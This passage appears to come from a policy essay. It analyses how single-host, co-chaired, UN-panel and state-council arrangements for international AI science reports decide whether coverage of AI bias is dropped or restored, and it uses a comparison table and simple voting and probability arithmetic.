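| Authors | Drop: staff who suggest no specialists on bias. Restore: the chair, by adding one | Drop: both staffs, if neither suggests a specialist. Restore: the co-chairs | Drop: the Secretary-General and General Assembly, through appointments. Restore: the panel, by consulting outsiders | Drop: the expert committee, by appointing no specialist. Restore: the same committee |
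| Drafting and review | Drop: the writers or the chair. Restore: the chair, if reviewers persuade him | Drop: the writers, if the co-chairs accept it. Restore: the co-chairs | Drop: a working group or hurried drafters. Restore: the full panel | Drop: a working group. Restore: the expert committee |
| Final text | Drop: the chair. Restore: the chair; others can only record dissent | Drop or restore: the co-chairs | Drop or restore: the panel; one member can print a dissent | Drop or restore: 27 of 40 states; one state can add a footnote |

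With a single host, one person, the chair, can remove bias or reintroduce it at almost every stage. To keep a topic out, the host only has to persuade the chair or prevent the strongest arguments for it from reaching him. But a determined chair can resist alone, and readers know whom to hold responsible.

With two hosts, the result depends on what happens when the co-chairs disagree. Suppose each host wants to cut one topic in five, their wishes are unrelated, and each co-chair follows the host. A single host in full control would cut 20 per cent of the topics. If topics stay in unless both co-chairs agree to remove them, two hosts would cut only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if topics need both co-chairs' approval to go in, two hosts would cut 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Adding a second host can therefore make the problem worse unless topics in the previous outline stay in by default. If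 the two governments want much the same things, both figures move towards 20 per cent.

Once the UN panel's members are appointed, no government has a formal role in the text, so a state that objected to covering discrimination would have to work through several members or the staff. The panel's preliminary report does cover discrimination, in its section on human rights. Coverage of the topic is more likely to be shortened than removed, because 40 people have to agree on the text and a short report has little space for each topic.

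The state council needs a two-thirds vote to change the experts' draft, which protects whatever the experts have written. Suppose 18 of the 40 states want the report to cover bias and 22 would rather leave it out. Opponents would be five votes short of the 27 needed to delete a section on bias, and supporters would be nine votes short of adding one. The same 40 governments would let either draft stand, so the people who prepare it decide whether the report covers bias.

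Those people might not agree on which group should cover bias, which Morse and colleagues don't mention. It could go to the group on impacts, which covers privacy, or to the group on capabilities and risks, which covers malfunctions, where the AI Safety Report placed bias in 2025. If each group leaves it to the other, the topic could be dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. If the group on capabilities and risks takes it, bias would be handled by a group with Britain's institute as vice-chair.

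The final report also needs a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it unless the experts removed the section. The proposal gives the experts some protection, because the working groups would already have published their own reports. If one of those covered bias, it would still be public even if states rejected the annual report.
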